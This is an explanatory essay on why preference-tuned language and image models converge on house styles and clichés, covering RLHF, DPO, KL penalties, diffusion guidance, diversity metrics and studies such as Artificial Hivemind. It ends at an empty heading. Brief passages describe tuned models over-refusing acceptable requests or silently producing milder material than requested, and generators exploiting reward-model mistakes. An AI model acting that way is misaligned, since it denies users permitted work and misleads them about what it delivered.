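# Why preference-tuned text and image models share recognisable styles and clichés

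## How text and image models are tuned to preferences

Most chatbots and image generators in public use go through two broad phases of training. Developers first train a *base model* to predict text, or to reproduce images, from a large general collection. *Post-training* then turns the base model into a product. Much of it is *preference tuning*, which adjusts the model to produce outputs that people, or models standing in for people, choose over the alternatives. Tuned models are easier to use than base models, but they tend to have a *house style*, a recognisable default manner that recurs even when a request would allow many others.

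In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four small current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI for a story 20,000 times in total, with no further instruction. Just over half of the stories contained a lighthouse, and more than a quarter contained the name Elias.

The counterpart in images is known as the "AI look". Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the launch post for an image model built to avoid that look, identifies oversaturated textures as a flaw. A set of technical notes, *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), lists simple symmetric compositions and softened surfaces as other features.

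### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole continuation is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Base-model training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the training text.

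Predicting the next token of a web page is different from following a user's instructions, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the early assistant model InstructGPT. Asked for a story about a bear, a base model may write the story or a list of more writing exercises, since the web contains both.

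*Temperature* is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities from which the program draws a token. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they sum to one. Suppose a model gives three possible names for a character probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A temperature of 0.5 raises the most likely name to 66%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 42%.

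The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* claims that post-training makes the temperature setting useless, which is too strong if taken literally. If tuning has pushed one name to 98% and left the other two at 1% each, a temperature of 2 still lowers the first name to 83%. But lowering it to 50% would take a temperature of about 6.6, and because the setting applies to every token, the rest of the story would turn to nonsense at a temperature well below that.

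### Demonstrations, rewards and pairs

InstructGPT is old, but its three training steps are still a good illustration because OpenAI described them in detail. The company hired 40 contractors, who wrote model answers for about 13,000 prompts. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is ordinary next-token training on such answers. Each update raises the probability of the tokens in the demonstration and, since probabilities sum to one, lowers the probability of everything else. A model that learned this perfectly would reproduce its examples in the same proportions as they appeared in training. If half the contractors set their stories at sea, the model would set its stories at sea half the time.

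The contractors also ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings, over 33,000 prompts, to train a *reward model*. This is a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual assumption behind it is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out as follows. If two answers have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the chance that a judge prefers the first depends only on the difference between them:

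$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scored answer's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Disagreement among the judges only narrows the gap between two scores, which don't record who preferred which answer.

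*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) then trains the SFT model using the reward model's scores. The SFT model writes answers to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores each one, and the algorithm makes answers that did better than expected more probable and those that did worse less probable. Training no longer aims to match the proportions in the demonstrations, so an answer that scores well becomes more probable however rarely people would write it.

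Without a constraint, this procedure could put all the probability on whichever answers the reward model scores highest, including ones it scores highly by mistake. Developers therefore subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues say that the penalty keeps the generator to the kinds of answer that the reward model scores accurately, and that it preserves diversity by stopping the generator from collapsing onto single high-scoring answers. The best solution to the penalised problem is the starting model's distribution reweighted by reward, so the amount of diversity preserved depends on how much weight the developer gives the penalty.

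Developers put up with the complications because of the gains. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3, the base model of the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with about a hundredth of the parameters to GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that these models were tuned mostly to the preferences of their labellers and researchers, rather than to "human values" in any broader sense.

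*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) aims at the same penalised objective without using a separate reward model or generating new answers during training. For each pair of preferred and rejected answers, it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. It makes larger updates for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

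However, this training depends only on the gap between the two answers' probabilities, which can widen even when both fall. *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes an image model from the company Krea and reports that training often made both samples in a pair less likely, at different rates. The lost probability moves to other outputs, and the pair does not determine which ones. Krea's model drifted away from what it had learned in pretraining and began to produce visible artefacts, so the team changed the method to limit the drift.

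### From noise to a picture

Most of the image models in this literature are *diffusion* or *flow* models, which don't generate by choosing a next token. To train a diffusion model, developers add varying amounts of random noise to captioned pictures and train a network to estimate the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To generate a picture, a program starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the network to estimate the noise and remove a little of it, until a picture remains. A flow model learns a direction from noise towards pictures and follows it in steps. Krea 2 uses a common variant, rectified flow, which trains on straight paths between the two. In both designs, the prompt guides the result, and most of the variety among pictures made from the same prompt comes from the starting noise.

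The early steps contribute most to that variety. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated groups of images that shared their early steps and then diverged, and used a model of perceptual similarity to measure how alike the finished images were. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. Those steps settle the layout and the subject, while later ones mostly refine the surface. Liu and colleagues also found that the KL penalty is weakest in the noisy early steps, even though those steps affect variety most.

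*Guidance* makes an image match its prompt more closely. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced a version in which the network learns to make estimates both with and without a prompt. At each step of generation, the program computes both estimates, then moves from the unprompted one towards the prompted one and past it, by a distance that a guidance weight sets. This improves quality but reduces diversity, much as a low temperature does in text.

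The size of the trade-off depends on the weight. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports tests of weights from 3.5 to 7.5 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open image model. As the weight rose, two measures of variety, recall and the Vendi score, fell. Recall estimates how much of the range of real images the generated ones cover, and the Vendi score estimates the effective number of distinct images in a set.

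Guidance is a sampling setting that doesn't rely on human preferences, so some of the sameness in a commercial image generator's pictures may not come from tuning. The effects of guidance and tuning are hard to separate in practice. Lee and colleagues turned guidance off during reinforcement learning and found that the unguided pictures soon came much closer to guided ones, which suggests that tuning can teach the network to produce some of the effects of guidance without it.

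### Scores that stand in for taste

Developers of image models rely on automatic scores much as text developers rely on reward models. An *aesthetic predictor* is a model trained on people's ratings of pictures, and it typically scores a picture without using the prompt. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) introduced PickScore, which does use the prompt. Its data came from a web application in which users typed a prompt, received two images and chose one. A new image then replaced the one they rejected. According to *FestDPO* (2026), the second version of the dataset holds 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts, with images from several versions of Stable Diffusion and from Dreamlike Photoreal. Because all the images were generated, a score fitted to these choices reflects people's preferences among generated images, which is narrower than what they like in pictures generally.

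Developers use such scores at several points. Before training, they can use an aesthetic predictor to remove low-scoring pictures or show the model more high-scoring ones. Lee and colleagues distrust this, because a filter may mark down a photograph whose motion blur was deliberate. They used their quality scores only to remove extremely poor images.

During tuning, the score becomes the reward. *Position* (2025) describes a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained to raise its PickScore, and a version of Flux, Black Forest Labs' model family, trained on a similar human-preference score and a measure of how well the image fits the prompt. GRPO, a popular algorithm for this kind of tuning, generates a group of images for one prompt, scores each one separately, and makes images that score above the group's average more likely.

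Commercial pipelines combine these methods. Krea first trains Krea 2 with supervised fine-tuning on a small, hand-picked set of attractive images. It then applies preference optimisation, first on synthetic pairs and then on pairs judged by its staff. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning with separate rewards for aesthetics, prompt-following, text rendering and freedom from structural errors such as extra fingers.

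A service can also use a score after generation, by producing several candidates and showing only the highest-scoring one. This narrows what the user sees without changing the model. *Pick-a-Pic* recommends PickScore both for this ranking and for evaluating models. Evaluation requires care, because a model tuned towards a score will tend to do well when measured by that same score.

### Mode collapse and house style

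The term *mode collapse* comes from generative adversarial networks, an image-generation design from 2014. One network, the generator, produces images, and a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator is trained only to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real, and it can sometimes do this with a handful of convincing pictures. A generator trained on handwritten digits might produce excellent 1s and 7s but never a 4. A "mode" is a peak in the distribution of the data, and the generator has collapsed onto a few of them.

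Writers on tuned models borrowed the term and use it more loosely, to mean that a generator mostly produces a few kinds of output when many would be valid. The mechanism may be different. Preference tuning has no discriminator that learns alongside the generator, and a tuned language model still gives some probability to continuations it hardly ever produces.

House style is different from a lack of variety, though people often confuse them. A model can produce widely varied content in one recognisable style. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) found that the words that surged in scientific abstracts after ChatGPT's release were stylistic verbs and adjectives rather than content nouns. The abstracts reported different experiments in the same flowery vocabulary. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's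 use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, largely in metaphors, across questions and answers that had little else in common. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward intended for an optional "Nerdy" personality.

A model can also collapse without having a recognisable style. If it gives the same number whenever someone asks for a random one, it has collapsed about as far as possible, but a bare number has no style. A user who asks once won't notice the repetition, which shows only across many outputs, whereas a reader who knows a house style may recognise it in a single paragraph.

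The two often do occur together. Krea 2 includes a prompt expander, a language model that turns a user's short request into a detailed description for the image model. Lee and colleagues warn that the expander can settle on one safe, high-scoring house style. They added a reward for visual differences among images made from the same prompt, and variety quickly collapsed when they let the weight of that reward fall too low. This is a developer's account of its own system, without published figures for the collapse, but the evidence comes from changing the reward directly.

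### Safety tuning and the competing explanations

*Safety tuning* is post-training meant to stop a model from producing harmful, illegal or offensive content. It uses the methods already described: demonstrations of declining, preference pairs that favour the harmless answer, or a reward for harmlessness. One result is *refusal*, where the model declines a request outright, and *over-refusal* is declining a request that is acceptable. A model can also comply but produce milder material than requested, which is harder to detect because the output includes no notice of the change.

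Other safeguards work outside tuning. The model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea dev* describes filtering sexual and other unsuitable material out of the pretraining data and refers developers to separate content filters.

Four explanations of the sameness follow from these procedures, and more than one may be true. Maximising a reward may narrow the output by itself, whatever the judges like, because a reward for single outputs does not measure variety across outputs. The style may reflect the judges' average taste, since a score fitted to many people's pooled choices will favour what most of them find agreeable. The style may also come from the training data, through both the examples that developers select and the model output that ends up in later training sets. Finally, safety tuning may make content bland by teaching models to avoid anything risky. Hamilton and Mimno suspect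 this of their lighthouse stories, but they left testing it to future work.

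## What sameness looks like and how well it has been measured

Someone who complains that AI output is all the same could mean any of four things:

- A model repeats itself when it receives the same prompt many times.
- Different models give similar answers to the same prompt.
- Model prose differs from human prose.
- Readers recognise particular tics, such as a favourite name or turn of phrase.

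Any of these can be true without the others. Two models could each open every story with its own stock sentence, repeating themselves without resembling each other. The distinction also matters for explaining the sameness. A reward that doesn't depend on variety might explain why one model keeps using a metaphor, but it wouldn't by itself explain why competing companies' models use the same one.

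### Turning similarity into a number

Researchers usually measure repetition with *embeddings*. An embedding model turns a text or picture into a long list of numbers that defines an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Texts with similar meanings should get arrows that point in similar directions. The *cosine similarity* of two texts is 1 when their arrows point the same way and 0 when the arrows are at right angles, and their *embedding distance* is 1 minus the similarity. The mean embedding distance of a set is the average distance over every pair in it.

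Suppose a model writes four metaphors about time. Three are the same sentence about a river, and the fourth, which compares time to a thief, has a similarity of 0.6 to that sentence. Three of the six pairs have a similarity of 1 and three have 0.6, so the mean similarity is 0.8 and the mean distance is 0.2. If another model writes four different sentences and every pair has a similarity of 0.8, the mean distance is also 0.2, even though this model never repeated a sentence.

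The Vendi score, the effective number of distinct items, does differ between the two cases. To calculate it, write the similarities in a four-by-four table, divide every entry by four, and find the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. These are numbers that add up to one and measure how much of the set lies along each of several independent directions. The score is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

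Four identical texts score 1, and four texts with no similarity score 4. The set with the repeated river sentence has eigenvalues of about 0.86 and 0.14, so it scores 1.5. The set of four different sentences has one eigenvalue of 0.85 and three of 0.05, so it scores 1.8.

Both measures are limited by the quality of the embeddings, though. With a similarity of 0.8, the four different sentences could express four separate ideas or reword a single one, because short poetic sentences about time have a lot in common whatever they compare it to.

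### The Artificial Hivemind study

The best-known evidence of repetition within and between language models comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took requests people had sent to GPT-4, kept about 26,000 that had no single right answer, and picked 100 of these for testing. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models, using a temperature of 1 and top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step.

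For each model and request, the team averaged the similarity over all pairs among the 50 answers. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Pairs drawn at random from the whole collection had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of slim phone cases. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page, though this is less surprising because both models come from the same company. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or training on other models' output could explain the overlap between companies, but they couldn't test this because the training details are secret.

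In the example that people remember, the prompt was "Write a metaphor involving time". The team plotted all 1,250 answers in two dimensions and described two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

### One river and a long tail

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the metaphor test with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, most of them newer. They added eleven other topics, including love, silence and the internet, and collected 750 answers per topic.

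They first object that the plot loses most of the information by reducing hundreds of dimensions to two. Those two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the new answers, and capturing 90% took at least 60. The team then ran three clustering methods on the embeddings before any such reduction. The counts varied between methods, from 4 to 52 clusters per topic, so I wouldn't put weight on any one count, but none of the methods found just two clusters.

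A more convincing check used a language model, Claude Fable 5, instead of embeddings. It read each of the 750 answers about time and recorded what the answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, with some answers offering several metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled 2,150 answers from 43 open models, which Jiang's team had shared with them. A river appeared in 90.2% of those and weaving in only 3.3%.

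So the description of two clusters is wrong, but correcting it hardly makes the models look more varied. The river metaphor dominates, and its share rises to 85.1% among the 617 new answers that committed to a single metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this concentration but argue that the rare alternatives still matter, because a model that sometimes produces them can be pushed to do so more often. Rewording the prompt did raise their diversity measures. However, most of the rare metaphors came from five models that tended to answer with several options. The other ten models may have far fewer alternatives to bring out.

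Of the twelve topics, time also produced the most similar answers within each model, so a reader who generalises from the river example to every open-ended request will overestimate the repetition.

### Similar compared with what?

The more important criticism is that beating the baseline shows only that the models stay on topic. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to different requests. Almost any two answers to the same request will be more alike than answers to different ones, whoever wrote them, because they share a topic, much of their vocabulary and often a length.

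Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified these pairs in the shared answers by clustering the embeddings and, separately, by having a language model sort the answers by idea. The median similarity was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second, not far below the 0.8 that Jiang's team had treated as a sign of convergence.

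| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (sorted by a language model) | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (sorted by clustering) | 32% |
| Same prompt, same model (Jiang and colleagues) | 61% |

The last figure is 3.1 times the 20% and 1.9 times the 32%. Some real repetition therefore remains under the stricter test, but far less than the original comparison implied.

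The ratio is rough. The 61% describes answers from the same model, in a run where Jiang's team used a sampling method meant to increase variety, whereas the pairs with different ideas came from a pool of 43 models. Part of the gap could therefore reflect each model's own phrasing rather than repeated ideas. The ratio could also understate the sameness, because a style shared by all the models would make answers with different ideas more similar and so raise the stricter baseline.

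Human answers to the same prompts could settle much of this, but neither team has them. The 31,250 human judgements that Jiang and colleagues collected were of model answers. People have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus. The models would be reproducing a human habit if 80% of people asked for a metaphor about time also wrote about a river, but they would be much narrower than the people they learned from if only 20% did. Even identical answers need this comparison because, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, people who complete the phrase "as busy as a ..." will often give the same word.

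It also matters which humans a model is compared with. One person who wrote fifty metaphors in a row would remember the earlier ones and avoid repeating them, while a model normally starts each conversation afresh. Fifty people who each write one metaphor are a better comparison for concerns about culture, since a popular model answers people who might otherwise have written their own. Such answers are now hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three prompts but left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

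Another of the original measurements also lacks a human comparison. For each request, Jiang's team took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and counted how many of the 25 models had produced them. The average was about eight. The count would be one if each model had its own distinct set of answers, and about 22 if the model made no difference to the answer. Eight is nearer to one, but nobody knows what 25 human writers would score.

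One result did carry over to the 2025 and 2026 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. The average similarity within a model was 0.805 over the twelve topics. Whatever this number measures, it was in line with the original study.

### Counting names and words

Comparing names avoids part of the problem, because a program can check whether two characters share a name without judging how similar their stories are. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde analysed 44,782 stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five given elements in a fixed order. The total includes stories written under several methods for reducing repetition, so only some came from the ordinary prompt.

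The main measure is the chance that two characters picked at random from one model's stories have the same name. If three out of four characters are called Elara, three of the six possible pairs match, so the chance is 50%. With the ordinary prompt, the average was 7.3%, and more than a fifth of the characters had the most common name. Asking the models to avoid clichéd names made no significant difference.

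This is strong evidence that models repeat themselves, but weaker evidence that they resemble each other. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most frequent names in all four languages. But Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, favoured Tiber, while Ministral 3 14B favoured Elias and Qwen 3.6 35B favoured Elara. The amount of repetition also varied, with a 3.8% chance of a shared name for GPT-5.4 Nano and an 18.8% chance for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The 20 models are also not independent cases, because they include several versions of the same system, with and without image input or extended reasoning.

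Stock phrases were more consistent across models. Mozo Quesada and colleagues looked at the first four words of sentences and found that the most common Spanish phrase for introducing a plot turn mid-story appeared in the output of all 20 models, and the French equivalent in 19.

The study compares the generated names with birth records. In French, 16.6% of the generated characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of births. That gap is too large for the models to be simply copying how often parents choose each name. But novelists don't follow birth rates either. They may want a name that suggests an age or a class, or one that no other character has. A fairer test would use names from human short stories written from the same prompts, but the study has none.

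Sameness also appears in single words. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) gave six small open models a standard creativity test, in which they had to list ten words as different in meaning from each other as possible. On average, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of all the words it produced. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent words in all three model families (Llama, Phi and Qwen).

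The six models did well on the test itself, averaging around the 88th percentile of a human sample when Schapiro and colleagues used prompting to improve the results. But the score depends only on the distances between words within one list, so a model can score highly by giving nearly the same far-apart words every time. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* reports a similar result for prose. In one group of texts, the model-written ones scored about twice as high as the human ones on a measure of varied vocabulary, but a model could still use the same varied vocabulary in every text.

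### How model prose differs from human prose

Comparisons of prose usually include a human baseline, since researchers can give a model the first half of a human text and compare its continuation with the real one. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Brown and colleagues, 2024) used this design to compare grammar and rhetoric. According to a summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), the researchers gave six models 500-word openings, asked for 500 more words, and counted 66 linguistic features in the results.

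The tuned models used present participial clauses (such as "smiling at the crowd, she left") two to five times as often as the human writers did, and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives) 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than a hundred times as often as the human writers. Reinhart's notes page, *llm style*, adds that GPT-4o and Llama 3 tended to write in a dense, academic style even when the prompt was fiction or a television script.

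The published version of *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025) reports that tuned models' writing differed more from human writing than base models' did. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) similarly found that a Llama 3.1 base model matched human style best overall. These results make post-training a plausible source of the unusual grammar. They don't establish how much variety post-training removes, because a model could move away from human averages while remaining just as varied.

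Essays written with language models have less of a personal voice. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that they contained 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. Even when the researchers asked models for minimal edits to existing essays, the number of pronouns fell by 31% to 56%.

Models still differ from one another in style. Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier to tell apart seven sources of text, human writers and the six models, and it was right 66% of the time, compared with about 14% for random guessing. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews by six more recent models formed separate clusters when reduced to two dimensions and plotted. The classifier is better evidence, because this plot has some of the same weaknesses as the one in the Hivemind study.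 *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) concludes that there is no single "AI language", because each model departs from human style in its own way.

The models can be distinguishable and still differ from each other less than people do. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of news writing in which human authors differed more from each other than from any of the models, and it describes the models as acting like an "average" writer. If this holds beyond news writing, replacing many authors with several competing models would reduce variety, even though an expert could tell the models apart.

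There is less evidence about what readers notice. Word counts identify phrases that readers could learn to recognise, but don't show whether they do. Habits that many people associate with AI writing, such as using em dashes, may be limited to some models. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on ten essay topics. The base version used four em dashes in about 8,200 words, and the tuned version used none in about 9,200. Four dashes are too few to draw much of a conclusion about tuning, but the tuned model is a clear exception to the stereotype.

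Readers may also miss repetition that is obvious in a large collection. Mozo Quesada and colleagues showed three readers pairs of stories, some with a model's usual names and some with names chosen by a method designed to avoid repeats. Excluding ties, the readers found the less repetitive names more natural in six of eight comparisons, a result that could easily be due to chance.

### What happens when images and captions loop

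*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) demonstrates convergence in images. The researchers connected an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. The generator made a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it in 50 words or fewer, and the description became the next prompt. They ran this loop for 100 steps from each of 100 deliberately varied prompts, at seven temperature settings for the descriptions, for a total of 700 runs.

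One run began with a prime minister studying documents about a peace deal, then moved to people reading in a library. The library grew grander until it became a luxurious room with a red colour scheme. The runs kept ending in a few kinds of scene, which Hintze and colleagues call "visual elevator music", including gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors, city streets at night and stormy lighthouses, which are also common in the stories in Hamilton and Mimno's study.

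They sorted the final descriptions into 12 motifs, but the same method found roughly 15 to 20 clusters when they analysed each temperature separately. Overlap between the temperatures could explain why pooling the runs didn't raise the count much, but not why the count fell, since the pooled set contains everything in the separate ones. The method probably drew broader categories when it had more data. Some of the 12 are very broad, such as "domestic scenes and food imagery". The convergence is visible in the pictures, but the number of motifs depends on how finely one sorts them.

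The loop also measures drift over many steps rather than the variety a user gets from one prompt. A person who asks for a picture of a prime minister sees only the first step. Small biases that would be hard to notice in a single picture can build up over the run, and each short description discards details that the generator must then replace with likely ones. In Bartlett's experiments from the 1930s, which Hintze and colleagues cite, stories and drawings passed from person to person also drifted towards what the participants already expected.

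The captions appear to matter more than the image generator. A generator capable of varied images will still produce cathedrals if the captions keep describing them. The team repeated the test with every combination of four generators and four captioning models. The choice of captioning model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed from step to step, and the choice of generator for only 0.2%, so most of the variation came from neither.

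Hintze told Scimex, a science news service, that he suspects the training images determine which scenes appear, because their common denominator is "what we take pictures of". The experiment can't separate the effect of the training images from that of preference tuning, because it didn't compare the same model before and after tuning. It also ran Stable Diffusion XL at its default guidance weight of 7.5, and strong guidance reduces variety by itself. In longer runs of up to 1,000 steps, the pictures sometimes kept one motif for hundreds of steps and then switched abruptly to another generic one.

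## The view that maximising a reward narrows output by itself

Hintze and colleagues' loops could not separate the effect of preference tuning from that of the training images. One way to isolate the effect of tuning is to calculate what model it would produce if it succeeded completely. That model depends only on the starting model, the reward and the KL penalty. Under common settings, it gives nearly the same kind of answer every time, even if the judges were almost evenly split.

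### What perfect tuning would produce

Take a single prompt. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives the answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ the tuned model's probability of giving it, and $r(y)$ its reward. RLHF searches for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the starting model, which the developer weights by $\beta$.

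To find the maximum, multiply each starting probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the $\pi_0$ terms and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

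The remaining sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so the best possible tuned model is $\pi^*$. DPO is designed to reach the same $\pi^*$.

Suppose a model writes half its stories in style A and half in style B before tuning, and 60% of judges prefer A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap $d$ between the styles satisfies $1/(1+e^{-d}) = 0.6$, so $e^d = 1.5$ and $d$ is about 0.41. The odds of A against B in the tuned model are then $1.5^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the model uses A 60% of the time, which matches the judges. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and the model uses A about 98% of the time.

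In the second case, the reward model matched the judges' split exactly and training found the true optimum, but the trained model still almost always produced what a modest majority of judges had preferred.

### A target that is narrow by construction

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) built a general argument on the formula. They concluded that under common settings the penalised objective often has no varied solution, even with unlimited computing power, good data and perfect optimisation. ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, published the work as *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026).

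The argument compares two answers at a time, which removes $Z$:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If the starting model gives two answers equally often, then for a given $\beta$ the ratio of their probabilities after training depends only on the gap between their rewards, and grows exponentially with it. With a gap of 0.1 and a $\beta$ of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the better answer becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.1 means that only 52.5% of judges prefer the better answer. The ratio won't be this large for every chatbot, because the effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

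If two answers have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the starting model, whatever the value of $\beta$. A good answer that the starting model rarely gave therefore remains just as rare relative to an equally good common one. Equal rewards are common in training on mathematics, where every correct answer scores 1 and every wrong answer 0.

When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, one value of $\beta$ makes the two answers equally likely. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the first answer had a reward of 0.75 and a starting probability of about 1.7%, and the second had a reward of 1 and a starting probability of about 0.26%. They were equally likely at a $\beta$ of about 0.132. At 0.15 the first answer was still more likely, and at 0.10 the second was. By the formula, the second answer would be about ten billion times as likely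 as the first at 0.01. A developer could in principle choose $\beta$ to balance these two answers, but the same value wouldn't balance other pairs with different rewards and starting probabilities.

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards instead. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the answers above it, the algorithm picks the one that the starting model finds most likely, called the anchor $z$, and gives every other good answer $y$ the reward

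$$r(z) + \beta\,\bigl(\ln\pi_0(z) - \ln\pi_0(y)\bigr)$$

A good answer therefore gets a bonus for having been rare. When this reward goes into the formula for $\pi^*$, the two $\pi_0(y)$ terms cancel and every good answer ends up with the same probability. Answers below the threshold keep their old rewards.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to output either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted, and anything else earned 0. They tried several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds. With ordinary training, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers in all but one run, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. With MARA, the model learned the format and still produced both numbers about equally often in many runs.

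The formula for $\pi^*$ doesn't fully explain the failure of ordinary training here. Since both numbers had the same reward, the ideal solution would have kept them in their starting proportions, yet some of the runs settled on 2, the less likely number. The training process must have added some narrowing of its own, plausibly because a number that happens to come up more often gets more updates in its favour, which makes it come up more often still. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward, and describes the KL penalty as merely opposing that pressure. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that a common outcome gets a smaller reward each time it appears.

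In a more realistic test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat requests with a learned reward model, then evaluated it on creative questions. RLOO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, like GRPO. MARA appears here in its two versions, one for each direction of the KL penalty.

| Training | Reward on a second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Diversity by embeddings |
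|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The effect in these results is much smaller than the theory predicts. Ordinary training reduced the number of distinct kinds of answer by at most 0.13, with standard errors of about 0.25, and another diversity measure, based on word sequences, rose. Diversity measured by embeddings fell, but MARA didn't restore it. The best evidence for MARA is the 4.62 in the last row, which is higher than RLOO's 3.88 by only about two standard errors. The loss may be small because the starting model was already a chat model and had less variety to lose.

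### Preference collapse

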